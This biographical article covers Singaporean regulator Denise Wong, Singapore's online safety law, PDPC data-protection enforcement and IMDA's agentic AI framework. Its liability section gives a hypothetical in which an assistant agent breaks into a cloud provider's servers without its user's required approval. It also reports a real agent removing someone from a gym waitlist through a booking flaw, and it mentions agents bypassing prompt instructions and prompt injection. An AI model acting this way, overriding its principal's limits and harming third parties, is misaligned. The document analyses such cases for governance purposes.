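# Denise Wong: Public Service Career and Role in Singapore's AI Governance

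## From the courts to online safety regulation: her career to 2023

Denise Wong is a Singaporean public official who oversees the country's policy on data protection and artificial intelligence (AI) governance. She worked as a lawyer in the courts and for the Attorney-General before moving into technology regulation in 2021. She has been Commissioner of the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), Singapore's data protection regulator, since 1 April 2026, according to PDPC's *Ms Denise Wong Appointed as Commissioner of Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission* (2026). She remains Assistant Chief Executive of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in charge of its Data Innovation and Protection Group. An event profile from early 2026, Asia Tech x Singapore's *Denise Wong*, also lists her as Co-Director of the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Co-Chair of the Global Partnership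 on AI, an intergovernmental body. Like most online profiles of her, it predates the April appointment and gives her title as Deputy Commissioner.

### IMDA, its ministry and the PDPC

IMDA is a statutory board, an agency created by an act of Parliament that has its own chief executive and staff but answers to a ministry. The government formed it in 2016 by merging its infocomm and media authorities, according to Lingua Sinica's *Infocomm Media Development Authority*. It covers telecoms, broadcasting, digital media and data protection, and it promotes these industries as well as regulating them. It answers to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), which was still called the Ministry of Communications and Information in 2022. Roughly, the minister takes bills to Parliament and answers for them there, while IMDA writes the detailed rules and enforces them. In practice,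 their roles overlap somewhat. In an interview with Roy Choudhury (2024), *Denise Wong, Assistant Chief Executive and Deputy Commissioner of PDPC*, Wong described overseeing data and AI governance policy while "working closely with" the ministry.

The PDPC is part of IMDA, so some officials hold titles in both. IMDA's *Data Innovation & Protection* places the PDPC in the group that Wong heads, alongside the teams for AI and data innovation and for ecosystem development. The PDPC has two divisions, one for policy and technology and one for consumer services and investigation. In 2024, IMDA's chief executive, Lew Chuen Hong, was also the PDPC's Commissioner, and Wong was his deputy there, according to the Singapore Government Directory's *Data Innovation and Protection Group*. Ng Cher Pong, who succeeded Lew at IMDA in November 2025, also held the Commissioner's title until it passed to Wong.

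### Three legal posts

Wong began her career in law. The fullest official account, the Internet Governance Forum's *Ms. Denise Wong*, lists her as a Justices' Law Clerk and Assistant Registrar at the Supreme Court, and then as State Counsel in the Civil Division of the Attorney-General's Chambers.

A Justices' Law Clerk does legal research for the judges of the Supreme Court. An Assistant Registrar makes decisions, mostly on applications that come up before trial. In the Singapore High Court's *SGHC 112* (2026), for example, one party in a property dispute applied to have the other's claim thrown out without a full hearing. An assistant registrar refused and gave written reasons, and the applicant appealed to a judge.

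Wong moved from the courts to become a State Counsel, one of the government's lawyers. According to the Singapore Government Directory, the Attorney-General's Chambers advises the government on legal matters, represents the state in litigation, and drafts contracts, treaties and legislation. Its Civil Division handles the non-criminal part of that work.

The official biographies give no dates for any of the three posts. The OECD's *Denise Wong* repeats the Internet Governance Forum's text, which puts the whole period under the words "Earlier in her career". It is therefore unclear when she started, how long she stayed in each job, and whether she went to IMDA straight from the Chambers. The sequence is familiar in Singapore's public service. Valerie Thean, now a Deputy Attorney-General, was first posted as a Justices' Law Clerk and later served as an Assistant Registrar and as Senior State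 Counsel, according to the Attorney-General's Chambers.

### The gap in the law on online harms

Wong joined IMDA as Cluster Director for Strategic Policy and Operations on 1 September 2021, the first firm date in her career. The cluster belonged to the media side of the agency. The Singapore Government Directory's *Media Policy & Content* shows that in 2024 it came under the Assistant Chief Executive for media policy and content and was run by Vanessa Yeo. So Wong's first job at IMDA was in content regulation, where the main work was a new law on social media.

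Singapore already had laws against online falsehoods, foreign interference and harassment, and IMDA could act against harmful material on websites under the Broadcasting Act. But Singapore lacked legal authority over the large social media companies, which run their services from abroad and fell outside that Act. Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, made this gap central to her case to Parliament. Teo (2022), in *Second Reading Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo*, cited a June 2022 ministry survey of 1,053 residents, in which almost 80% were concerned about online harms and about three in five users had come across harmful content on social media. She also cited the death of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old who took her own life after seeing thousands of posts on suicide and self-harm.

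Her two local examples better explain why the law took the form it did. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when supermarkets were supposedly out of toilet paper, someone suggested in a post that people use the Bible and the Quran instead. The platform left the post up until IMDA intervened. In May 2021, a poll on a smaller service that invited users to rank local female Islamic teachers sexually went viral. A global company's moderators had missed what a local reader would see at once, and a service too small to attract routine supervision had still done serious damage. IMDA had for some time been privately asking platforms to remove such content, but it had no power to make them do so.

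### What the 2022 Act lets IMDA do

The Online Safety (Miscellaneous Amendments) Act closes the gap by adding a new part to the Broadcasting Act. The new part covers "online communication services" that people in Singapore can access, wherever the provider is, but only the types that the minister lists in a schedule. At first, the schedule listed only social media services.

Teo compared the scheme to fire safety. A fire code obliges building owners to prevent fires, and firefighters deal with the ones that start anyway. The code here is a code of practice, which binds only the services that IMDA designates for their reach or impact. The firefighting power applies to any social media service, large or small, and lets IMDA issue directions about "egregious content". In Parliament of Singapore's *Online Safety (Miscellaneous Amendments) Bill* (2022), that term takes in material that:

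- advocates or instructs on suicide, self-harm, physical or sexual violence, or terrorism;
- sexually exploits children;
- encourages conduct that obstructs public health measures or creates a public health risk;
- is likely to stir up hostility between racial or religious groups.

IMDA can add further categories by regulation, with the minister's approval.

MDDI's *First Reading of Online Safety (Miscellaneous Amendments) Bill* (2022) describes three directions. IMDA can order a service to stop users in Singapore from seeing a particular post, or to cut off an account, group or channel that is spreading the material to them. If the service refuses, IMDA can order internet access providers to block the whole service in Singapore. For content that could cause serious harm, Teo expected deadlines measured in hours.

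These powers do not cover private messages, but calling a group private does not exempt it. IMDA must consider how many people can access the group, what restrictions apply and how the members are connected. A login or subscription fee does not count as a restriction.

The Bill set these maximum penalties, in Singapore dollars:

| Breach | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a direction on egregious content | The social media service | $1 million fine, plus $100,000 for each day the offence continues after conviction |
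| Ignoring a blocking direction | The internet access provider | $20,000 a day, up to $500,000 in total |
| Failing to comply with the code of practice | The designated service | $1 million penalty, which IMDA imposes without a prosecution |
| Ignoring an order to remedy a breach of the code | The designated service | $1 million fine, plus $100,000 for each day the offence continues after conviction |

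A provider has a defence if it can prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. Before penalising a breach of the code, IMDA must give the provider written notice and at least 14 days to respond.

One member, Desmond Choo, asked whether the sums were too small to deter anyone. In MDDI's *Closing Speech by Minister Josephine at the 2nd Reading* (2022), Teo answered that they matched Singapore's other laws covering social media, that repeated penalties would hurt a company's reputation, and that blocking remained available as a last resort. But blocking is a limited backstop, because the Bill lets IMDA block a service only after it defies a direction about egregious content. A company that obeys these directions but neglects the code faces only financial penalties, and $1 million is little to the owner of a service with billions of users.

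Members also pressed Teo on who would judge what counts as harmful. Several asked for a committee to set or review the thresholds, and Gerald Giam and Leon Perera wanted assurances that the government would not use the law to curb free expression. Teo replied that IMDA can issue codes only for limited purposes and that the constitution protects speech, but she left the judgement with IMDA. In urgent cases, outside consultation would come after IMDA's decision. A company that objects can appeal to the minister, who oversees IMDA, and then ask a court to review the minister's decision. These appeals are a real check, but the arrangement still relies heavily on the officials who make the initial decision.

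### Her part in the law

Teo announced in March 2022 that the government would bring in online safety measures. The ministry consulted the public in July and August and received more than 600 responses, and the Bill had its first reading on 3 October. All 16 members who spoke in the debate supported it, and Parliament passed it unanimously on 9 November (Tan, 2022, *Online Safety Bill passed in Parliament to protect S'poreans, especially the young*). SCL's *The Online Safety (Miscellaneous Amendments) Bill* (2023) remarked on how quickly the Bill passed, four months after the consultation began. The Act took effect on 1 February 2023.

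Wong had been at IMDA for six months when Teo made the announcement and for just over fourteen when the Bill passed. The Internet Governance Forum's biography credits her with having "led a team to bring legislative amendments through Parliament". A 2023 speaker profile from CPDP, a privacy conference in Brussels, credits her with leading the amendments themselves. The more modest wording fits the public record better, because the government decided to legislate, Teo defended the Bill, and Parliament enacted it. Officials in Wong's position do work such as turning a policy into workable clauses, talking to the companies and preparing the minister for questions. In her closing speech Teo thanked members for their concern for "the teams working behind the scenes" but named none of the officials, and no public document ties a particular provision to Wong.

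There is still reason to take the credit seriously, because the passage on online harms in her official biography is specific to her. Much of the biography describes the job and would fit anyone who held it. The lines about her present group are almost word for word those in Development Asia's *Zee Kin Yeong*, a profile of the man who held the same two posts before her, but that profile has no counterpart to the passage on online harms. The passage recurs in several official profiles, although these plainly share one text and count as a single source.

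### The code of practice and the Online Communications Office

IMDA published a draft code in October 2022, while the Bill was still before Parliament, after talks with Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, TikTok, Twitter and HardwareZone, a local forum. Those six became the first designated services; IMDA's *Designated Social Media Services* (2023) lists Twitter under its later name, X. The final version of the code, IMDA's *Code of Practice for Online Safety* (2023), came into force on 18 July 2023 and covers sexual content, violence, suicide and self-harm, cyberbullying, threats to public health, and vice and organised crime.

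The code mostly sets outcomes and lets companies choose the method. Services must moderate harmful content, give users tools to limit what they see and who can contact them, and offer safety information, such as a suicide prevention hotline, to anyone who searches for high-risk terms. They must look for child sexual abuse material and terrorism content themselves, without waiting for complaints. Unless a service bars under-18s, it must give them accounts with stricter default settings, and it must not target them with content it reasonably knows to be harmful to them. Users must have an easy way to report content and request a review of the outcome. Each service also sends IMDA an annual report, for publication, on what users in Singapore encountered and how it responded to their reports. Companies may propose their own metrics, subject to IMDA's agreement, which makes the services harder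 to compare than a fixed list would.

The drafting and much of the negotiation of the code took place while Wong was Cluster Director. She left that role before the final text was published and the code took effect, and others have handled its enforcement.

After the amendments passed, Wong set up the Online Communications Office to regulate social media platforms. The biographies do not date this, but their order of events puts it between the vote in November 2022 and her move in mid-2023. IMDA's recruitment notice *Assistant Manager / Manager, Online Safety and Content Regulation* describes an office that designs, runs and enforces the agency's rules on online safety and misinformation. Another IMDA notice lists duties that include drafting and updating the codes, representing the agency in talks with industry, and watching for new risks. The office is the clearest example from this period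 of something Wong built herself, since creating a unit inside an agency is an administrative act and the official profiles credit her with it directly.

### Misinformation and telecom scams

Wong also oversaw teams that dealt with online misinformation and scams over telecom networks, though much less is public about this work. The main tool against misinformation is the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019 (POFMA), which IMDA enforces through its POFMA Office. Ministers decide whether a statement is false and whether to act on it, so the officials carry out orders and have little say over what is labelled false.

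IMDA's best-known measure against scams is a registry of sender names for text messages. Organisations that want a name to appear as the sender instead of a phone number must register it, and IMDA warns that messages from unregistered names will be labelled "Likely-SCAM". The biographies establish only that Wong supervised the teams. They do not connect her with this registry or with any particular order under POFMA.

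Her next post was at the PDPC, which already had a small part in the online safety scheme. Platforms need to know which users are children, and Teo had told Parliament that the PDPC would clarify that platforms may use personal data to find out. CPDP's 2023 profile lists Wong as Deputy Commissioner-Designate, due to take up the post formally on 1 July 2023.

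## Running data protection: Deputy Commissioner, then Commissioner

Wong was Deputy Commissioner of the PDPC for two years and nine months before she became Commissioner. As deputy, she oversaw the administration and enforcement of the Personal Data Protection Act 2012 (PDPA), which governs how private organisations handle personal data, but the Commissioner made the final decisions. According to the PDPC, the Commissioner sets the regulator's strategy, oversees all its regulatory and enforcement decisions, advises the Government on data protection and leads the PDPC when it represents Singapore abroad. Wong is the fifth Commissioner, according to *Singapore proposes mandatory notification when firms use personal data for AI training* (Lee, 2026).

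Unlike her two predecessors as Commissioner, Wong does not also run IMDA. She heads the data protection regulator while working under IMDA's chief executive in her other job.

### What the Act requires

The PDPA recognises both people's right to protect their personal data and organisations' need to use it. The main duties, as PDPC's *Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in AI Recommendation and Decision* (2024) and Rajah & Tann's *Navigating the Collection and Use of Personal Data in Generative AI Development* describe them, are:

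- **Consent:** an organisation must tell people why it wants their data and get their agreement, unless an exception applies.
- **Purpose limitation:** it may use the data only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate.
- **Protection:** it must make reasonable security arrangements.
- **Retention:** it must stop keeping personal data once the data has served its purpose.

People can also ask to see and correct the data an organisation holds on them. A contractor that processes data for a client has fewer duties, mainly protection and retention.

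### From a breach to a penalty

A case usually starts when an organisation reports a breach or someone complains. The PDPC investigates, sends the organisation a preliminary decision and considers its reply before issuing a final one. An organisation that admits the facts and the breach can ask for a faster procedure, and the admission counts in its favour. The PDPC can direct an organisation to fix what went wrong. It can also impose a financial penalty, but only if the breach was intentional or negligent.

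For breaches since 1 October 2022, the maximum penalty is 10% of an organisation's annual turnover in Singapore if that turnover exceeds S$10 million, and S$1 million otherwise.

Actual penalties are usually far smaller. In July 2025 the PDPC ordered Ezynetic, a software provider, to pay S$17,500 after hackers stole the data of 190,589 people and offered it for sale. It also told the company to get a cybersecurity certificate for its new network within nine months, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. In January 2026 the PDPC imposed the same penalty on another company for poor security and issued directions to it, according to *Breach of the Protection Obligation by Singapore Data Hub Pte Ltd* (PDPC, 2026). The highest penalty so far is the S$750,000 that Integrated Health Information Systems had to pay over a 2018 breach of patient data, according to Singapore Law Watch. The cap at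 the time was S$1 million.

### The Marina Bay Sands decision

*Marina Bay Sands Pte. Ltd* (2025), the PDPC's 90-page decision against a casino resort operator, is the best public account of its reasoning. In October 2023 an intruder copied the records of 665,495 members of the resort's loyalty programme, and the data later appeared for sale on the dark web.

The cause was a software migration that ended in March 2023. One employee manually listed the connections the company had to carry over to its new system and left out the resort museum's website. As a result, the new system did not check whether members who logged in there were requesting only their own records. Members' default PINs were four digits based on their birthdays, and the intruder got into six accounts by trying the same PIN on many. Because membership numbers were guessable, the intruder could use those six accounts to call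 up other members' names, email addresses, phone numbers, countries and membership tiers.

Marina Bay Sands admitted that it had failed to protect the data but denied negligence. It argued that it had given the job to its best-qualified employee and that this part of the migration could not be automated. The PDPC accepted that the work had to be manual, but said this made a second check more necessary. Under the PDPC's test, a breach is negligent if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and the safeguards fell below what a reasonable organisation would have had. In a January 2022 risk assessment, the company had identified the risk that misconfigured connections could expose user data. The vulnerability then remained for at least six months.

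The company also argued that the PDPC had no power to consider its turnover when setting the penalty, and that doing so was unequal treatment under the constitution. The PDPC replied that the Act ties the cap to turnover and requires penalties to deter. If penalties were too low, a large company could treat them as a cost of doing business.

To set the amount, the PDPC first fixes a ceiling for the case, which is generally lower for negligence than for intentional breaches. It then:

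1. rates the organisation's culpability and the harm;
2. picks a starting figure from those ratings;
3. adjusts the figure for aggravating and mitigating factors;
4. checks that the organisation can bear it;
5. takes a last look at whether the result is effective and proportionate.

In this case it rated culpability as low and harm as moderate, and reached a preliminary figure of S$450,000. The final penalty was S$315,000, the second-highest individual penalty under the Act, according to Lim, Alfred and Chen in *Singapore*.

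The S$315,000 penalty comes to about 47 cents for each person affected. The PDPC explained its steps but did not publish the percentage or the ceiling it applied, so outsiders cannot work out how it reached the figure. The PDPC wanted to avoid penalties that companies could treat as a cost of doing business, but it is hard to see S$315,000 as more than that for a company of this size.

Wong was Deputy Commissioner throughout the case, from the company's report to the decision. But Lew issued the decision as Commissioner, and Wong's part in it is not public.

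Enforcement decisions since April 2026 are more clearly her responsibility. In November 2026 the law firm Rajah & Tann was fined S$247,000 over the theft of data on more than 100,000 people, including bank account and insurance details. The Star's *Top Singapore law firm fined S$247,000 for data breach* (2026) reports that the firm's cybersecurity staff had dismissed warnings. Earlier that month, after a run of other breaches, the PDPC said it saw no clear link between them. It advised organisations to patch their systems, protect login details and encrypt sensitive data or store it offline (CNA's *No clear link between recent data breaches* (2026)).

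### When AI developers can skip consent

Much of the PDPC's policy work under Wong has been about applying the Act to AI. Its March 2024 guidelines cover systems that make recommendations, predictions or decisions, such as a film recommender or a bank's credit-scoring system. They set out two main exceptions that let a company train such systems on personal data without asking for consent again.

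The business improvement exception covers data that a company has already collected lawfully and wants to use to improve or develop products, run its operations better, understand its customers or personalise what it offers them. It applies only if the company could not reasonably reach its goal without data that identifies individuals, and if a reasonable person would consider the use appropriate. The PDPC's examples include a social media service that trains a recommendation engine on users' browsing history. Related companies can also share data under this exception.

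The research exception covers work with no immediate product planned, and it also lets unrelated companies share data. Its conditions are stricter. The research must have a clear public benefit, the company must not use the results to make decisions about the individuals, and any published results must not identify them. A company may pass the data to another only if asking for consent is also impracticable.

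A third exception, for "legitimate interests", can apply once a system is in use, for example to detect illegal activity. The company must show that the interest outweighs any harm to individuals and tell people it is relying on the exception.

The business improvement exception is broad. In judging whether a company needs personal data, the PDPC considers cost and common industry practice, so an industry's existing use of personal data can help justify further use. Companies generally do not have to disclose that they are relying on this exception or the research exception, so users of a social media service may never learn that their browsing history trained its recommendation engine.

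The consultation on these guidelines opened in July 2023, Wong's first month at the PDPC. CAIDG (2023), a research centre at Singapore Management University, argued that privacy matters far more when a company deploys an AI system than when it develops one. It also suggested that the legitimate interests exception might suit development better than the two exceptions in the draft. The final text still relies on those two for development and discusses legitimate interests only under deployment. Some respondents complained that the PDPC's closing note had not properly addressed their comments, and the PDPC published an addendum with further replies in April 2024 (PDPC, *Public Consultation for the Proposed Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data*, 2023).

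The guidelines are not legally binding, even on the PDPC. When asked how the PDPC would get companies to follow them, Wong said that they are its interpretation of the law, "so they are for compliance" (Wong (2024), in *Balancing Act*). In practice, a company can depart from the guidelines, but the PDPC, which wrote them, will decide whether the company broke the Act.

### Generative AI

The 2024 guidelines left out generative AI. In July that year, Wong said the PDPC was looking at it, and a year later she said it was still consulting industry "behind closed doors". A public consultation ran from 2 June to 1 July 2026, and the PDPC published the final guidelines on 20 July. Lee describes them as one of her main priorities as Commissioner.

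The guidance on consent requires more than a typical privacy notice provides. A company that needs users' consent to train a generative model must say so explicitly, and a general line about "new product development" is not enough, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). In Lee's example, a company building a text-to-speech feature should tell users that their voice recordings will be used to train the model, how the recordings help, and how to refuse or withdraw consent. Companies need fresh consent if training departs materially from the purpose they collected the data for. They also cannot make consent to training a condition of using a service unless it is reasonably necessary for the service, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Singapore's PDPC issues new advisory guidance on use of personal data* (2026).

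The rules on web-scraping, the automated copying of online material, are looser. Developers can use publicly available personal data without consent, so a company may need permission to train on its own customers' data but not on what strangers have posted in public. A paywall or registration page does not automatically make data private. Developers have to consider the barrier's purpose, how hard it is to get past and whether the same data is freely available elsewhere. If it is arguable whether the data is public, they must record their reasoning.

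### Privacy-enhancing technologies

Companies can avoid some of these questions by using privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), which reduce how much personal data they expose. IMDA runs a regulatory sandbox where companies test PETs on real business problems with guidance from the PDPC. Wong told Galvez (2026), in *Singapore's AI ambitions are reshaping role of its privacy regulator*, that the staff sometimes get into engineering details, such as advice to "add a salt to your hash".

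For example, two companies may want to know which customers they have in common without showing each other their lists. Each runs its customers' phone numbers through a hash function, which turns a number into a string of characters that is very hard to reverse, and they compare the strings. But because Singapore phone numbers have only eight digits, anyone who steals a list can hash all 100 million possibilities and look up the matches. The companies can prevent this by adding extra text, called a salt, to each number before hashing it, provided the salt is long and they keep it secret.

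Anonymised data falls outside the PDPA only if there is "no serious possibility" of re-identifying people from it. The unsalted list would probably fail that test. The salted one may fail too, because both companies know the salt and could reverse each other's lists. They could instead use secure multiparty computation, which lets them calculate the overlap without either seeing the other's data. Another option in the sandbox is a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer that processes data without its operator being able to see it.

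Wong has said smaller companies can start with simpler methods, such as anonymisation or synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones). The PDPC offers a free anonymisation tool and a guide to choosing a technique. In July 2026 it added a guide to federated learning, in which organisations train a shared model without pooling their raw data. Wong has also said privacy-enhancing technology (PET) products are getting cheaper and easier to use, but she gave no adoption figures.

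### The Trustmark and training

The Data Protection Trustmark certifies organisations with sound data protection practices. According to *PDPC's Denise Wong on Building Trust in Singapore's Data and AI Future* (Foo, 2025), Josephine Teo announced in July 2025 that it had become a national standard, SS 714:2025. When the PDPC announced Wong's promotion, it credited her with an "instrumental" role in this change and in the use of sandboxes. The praise comes from an employer that had just promoted her, but the new standard is at least a specific result from her time as deputy.

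Training is the other part of this work. More than 190,000 organisations have registered a data protection officer with the PDPC, and Wong wants these officers to learn about AI governance, cybersecurity and intellectual property as well as privacy law. In July 2026 IMDA signed a three-year memorandum of intent with the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), where she has held a board seat. The memorandum gives professionals in Singapore wider access to the association's courses and its AI governance certificate, according to Fintech News Singapore. MLex's *Singapore, IAPP extend AI governance partnership, expand professional training* (2026) describes it as a renewal.

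### Do protection and data use go "hand in hand"?

Wong's public views have been fairly consistent, except on whether protecting people's data has to be balanced against letting companies use it. In 2024 she talked about striking that balance. In 2025 she wanted "just the right amount of guardrails for maximal innovation". In July 2026 she told Galvez that she saw no need to balance the two and that they "come hand in hand".

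Wong argues for data protection on commercial grounds. She says customers want products that are safe as well as functional, so a company that builds in protection from the start can move faster and cope better when rules change. In DPEX Network's *PDPC Commissioner Denise Wong on Governing Agentic AI* (2026), she compared this to designing a car with seatbelts. She also said that guidance should "not be too prescriptive", because small companies have fewer resources. The generative AI guidelines follow that approach by requiring a clear notice but no standard template. Much of this is also government policy. Teo called data protection "key to business innovation" in *Opening Speech By Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Data Festival*.

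The claim holds up best for security, since neither Marina Bay Sands nor its members gained anything from the breach. But even there, the PDPC argues for larger penalties on the assumption that some companies will underinvest in protection unless doing so costs them money. The fines would hardly matter if the commercial advantage of trust were enough to make companies invest.

It is weaker for consent, where a company can profit from using data in ways its customers would refuse if asked. The PDPC's position inside IMDA matters here because IMDA's job includes helping the digital industry grow, and Wong's own group handles both data innovation and data protection. If a system the PDPC helped design in the sandbox later leaks data, the PDPC will also have to investigate a design it advised on.

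Parliament wrote both aims into the Act, so even an independent regulator would have to weigh them. Advice before launch can prevent harm that a fine would only punish, and the explicit notice for AI training does constrain companies. But the penalties described above are all for poor security, so they offer little evidence of how the PDPC would treat a profitable and secure use of data that people objected to.

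Two of the subjects Wong has picked out for her term are children's data and AI wearables, devices that could record people at work. On children's data, she wants to work with the companies that serve children and hear from children themselves. Asked where legitimate use of wearables by an employer ends and surveillance begins, she said that the PDPA's existing principles are the starting point and that the PDPC would work on the question over the next year or two. Those principles may not settle much, since the Act already counts managing an employment relationship among the purposes that can justify using data without consent.

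## AI governance at IMDA, the AI Verify Foundation and the AI Safety Institute

Wong is also Assistant Chief Executive of IMDA, where she is responsible for AI governance policy. This job covers a wider field than data protection but gives her much less power, because IMDA relies mainly on guidance that companies are free to ignore, while the PDPC can fine them. Her remit at IMDA also includes promoting the use of AI and data analytics in industry and building up Singapore's technical capabilities, according to her event profile, *Denise Wong*.

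### How IMDA makes a framework

The central documents are the Model AI Governance Frameworks. Singapore published the first in 2019 and revised it in 2020, then added one for generative AI in 2024 and one for agentic AI in 2026. IMDA staff generally collect current practice from companies and government agencies, publish a draft or first version, and revise it after taking comments. Testing tools follow, so companies can check whether their systems behave as the guidance recommends.

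IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation published a draft of the generative AI framework in January 2024 and the final version that May. It covers nine areas, including accountability, training data, incident reporting, security and independent testing. Under one proposal, developers would disclose basic facts about a model's data, test results and known risks in a standard form, like a food label. Wong called the framework her most impactful project of the year and told Roy Choudhury that it was "the first comprehensive framework for Gen AI governance". The framework is broad, but much of it sets directions for developers and policymakers and gives companies little detail on what to do.

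The agentic AI framework, which the Government launched in January 2026, is more specific. It is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Josephine Teo wanted it to spread know-how to smaller companies as well as large ones, according to The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026).

### The four pillars of the agentic framework

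An agent is usually a language model with access to tools, such as a web browser, a database or a payment system. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes what an agent can do from how freely it decides what to do. An agent that can read files but not change them can do only limited damage, even if it plans badly.

The first pillar is to assess and bound the risks upfront. A company should consider how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and what data and outside systems the agent can reach. It should then restrict the agent's tools and permissions to match. As a rule of thumb, an agent should not have more access than the person it acts for.

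The second is to make humans meaningfully accountable. People should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data. But after a long run of sensible requests, people start to approve them without checking, which is known as automation bias. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take, because very few refusals or very quick answers may be signs of this bias. If the reviewer is unreachable, the system should block the action by default.

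The third pillar, technical controls and processes, covers testing before release, a gradual rollout and monitoring afterwards. The fourth, enabling end-user responsibility, means telling users what the agent can do, what data it can access and what they are still responsible for. Employees also need training, partly so that they keep the skills to judge the agent's work.

Dayos, a Singapore software company, supplied one of the case studies. It sorted its internal IT requests by how bad an error would be, whether the error could be reversed and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer decides. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which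 include security changes. The case usefully illustrates the first pillar but is weak evidence that the approach works, because Dayos sells the software behind the agent and gives a figure for its savings but not for the agent's errors.

IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies. It has more case studies, the advice on tracking reviewers, and a section on what can go wrong when several agents interact. For example, rival companies' pricing agents might settle on higher prices without anyone telling them to collude. IMDA also applied the four pillars to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant with few security controls at launch. It advised organisations not to use OpenClaw in its current form for sensitive data or financial transactions. It also advised them to enforce human approval through the system itself where possible, because an agent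 may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt.

The acknowledgements list companies, professional bodies and government agencies, but no consumer association or trade union. They do not name individual officials, so Wong's contribution to the text is unclear. She describes it as joint work. In her interview with DPEX Network, she said the aim was to work out "what the different aspects of accountability are in an agentic AI workflow".

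### Who answers when an agent errs?

IMDA's discussion paper *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (May 2026) lists Wong as co-chair of the working group behind it, with Alexander Woon of the Singapore University of Social Sciences and Cheryl Seah of the law firm Drew & Napier. The other members came from law firms, universities, government and companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. The group met between March and May to discuss private law, meaning who has to compensate whom, and did not cover criminal or data protection law.

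The group worked through a hypothetical case. Alice uses a personal assistant agent from Company Y and has told it to check with her before any high-impact action. She asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. The agent needs her details from a document stored with a cloud provider, Z, whose service is down for maintenance. In its written reasoning, the agent identifies breaking into Z's servers as a high-impact action that requires Alice's permission. But Alice is asleep and the class may fill up, so the agent breaks in anyway. Z suffers further downtime and loses money. Other customers' documents become public, and some of those customers have their identities stolen.

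Y's terms of use make Alice responsible for whatever the agent does. But Z and its customers never agreed to those terms, so they would probably sue for negligence. They would have to show that someone owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and caused a foreseeable kind of loss. Each possible defendant has an answer:

| Possible defendant | What it controls | Its likely defence |
|---|---|---|
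| The model's developer | Training, safety tests and built-in limits on illegal actions | It could not foresee every use that others would make of the model |
| The maker of the tool that operates the browser | What the tool allows an agent to do | The tool worked as intended |
| Company Y | The agent's design, testing and approval features | Its link to Z and Z's customers was too remote to create a duty |
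| Alice | Her instructions and supervision | She told the agent to ask first and could not watch it constantly |

Proving the cause would also be hard. The agent's written reasoning suggests that a better instruction from Alice would have made no difference, but such reasoning does not always show what actually produced an action. The members also disagreed about foreseeability. Under the law, the type of harm generally has to be foreseeable, but the exact way it came about does not. A company that deploys a trading agent can foresee financial losses, even if it never imagined that the agent would steal from other accounts. It is harder to argue that hacking by a personal assistant is foreseeable. Some members replied that everyone now knows agents can behave unexpectedly, so those who build and use them have accepted the risk.

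Y looks like the most promising target for a claim if it left approval to Alice's prompt, because IMDA itself advises building such checks into the system. But everyone may have taken reasonable care, in which case the victims would recover nothing. Strict liability, which does not depend on fault, would avoid that outcome. One company could pay the victims first and then recover shares from the others. Opponents in the group worried that unlimited claims would keep companies out of the market, and that careful developers would be no better off than careless ones. Possible compromises include capping damages or applying strict liability only to high-risk uses.

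Most members thought that existing law could handle many cases, though claimants would face serious problems of cost and proof. The group did not choose between the two systems. Singapore's product liability rules are narrow and do not cover losses from AI, whereas the European Union's new rules will cover defective AI systems that go on sale there after 9 December 2026.

By October, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, was citing a similar real case from Australia, in which an agent asked to book a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waitlist. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports the case alongside more serious incidents.

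### AI Verify and its Foundation

AI Verify, the testing side of this work, is a toolkit that IMDA launched as a pilot in May 2022. IMDA set up the AI Verify Foundation in June 2023 to develop it with companies and open-source programmers. Wong moved to the PDPC in July 2023, after both launches, so she is unlikely to have founded either. Ong Chen Hui, an IMDA colleague, is credited with developing the toolkit, and Shameek Kundu is the Foundation's Executive Director. Wong's official biographies list no post at the Foundation or seat on its board. Her leadership is best described as oversight from IMDA, which owns the Foundation and works with it on policy.

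Suppose a bank wants to test a model that helps it decide on loans. Staff load the model into the toolkit with past applications whose outcomes they know, and pick a characteristic, such as sex, to check for fairness. The software compares the model's error rates for men and women, works out which inputs influence its decisions most, and measures how far its accuracy falls when the data changes slightly. Staff also complete a checklist on how the bank manages the system, with documents as evidence. The tests and checklist together cover 11 principles, including transparency, data governance and human oversight, and the toolkit combines the results in a report.

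An AI Verify report has no pass mark. If a bank's model wrongly rejects more women than men, the bank has to decide whether the gap is acceptable. AI Verify is useful for finding problems, but a company can complete the whole process and still run an unfair system. The checklist also depends on the company's own answers.

These technical tests suit models that classify or predict. For generative AI, the Foundation offers Project Moonshot, which runs sets of test questions on a language model and helps testers trying to provoke bad answers.

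### From a pilot to accredited testers

In February 2025, IMDA and the Foundation started the Global AI Assurance Pilot to learn how to test generative AI in real use. It paired 17 organisations deploying generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing companies. The testers assessed whole applications, because a good model can still give a wrong answer if the software around it supplies the wrong document.

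The pilot's findings came out in May 2025. Testers first had to decide which risks mattered for the particular use, which took more effort than running the tests. Suitable test data rarely existed, so they often had to create it. Checking only the final answer could miss errors in the steps before it. Many testers used a second language model to grade the answers, which is fast but needs careful design and human checks. The participants were volunteers, and the lessons were about how to test, so the pilot provides little evidence of how safe such applications generally are.

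In July 2025 the pilot became a standing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. It expanded the scope to include AI agents and risks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read.

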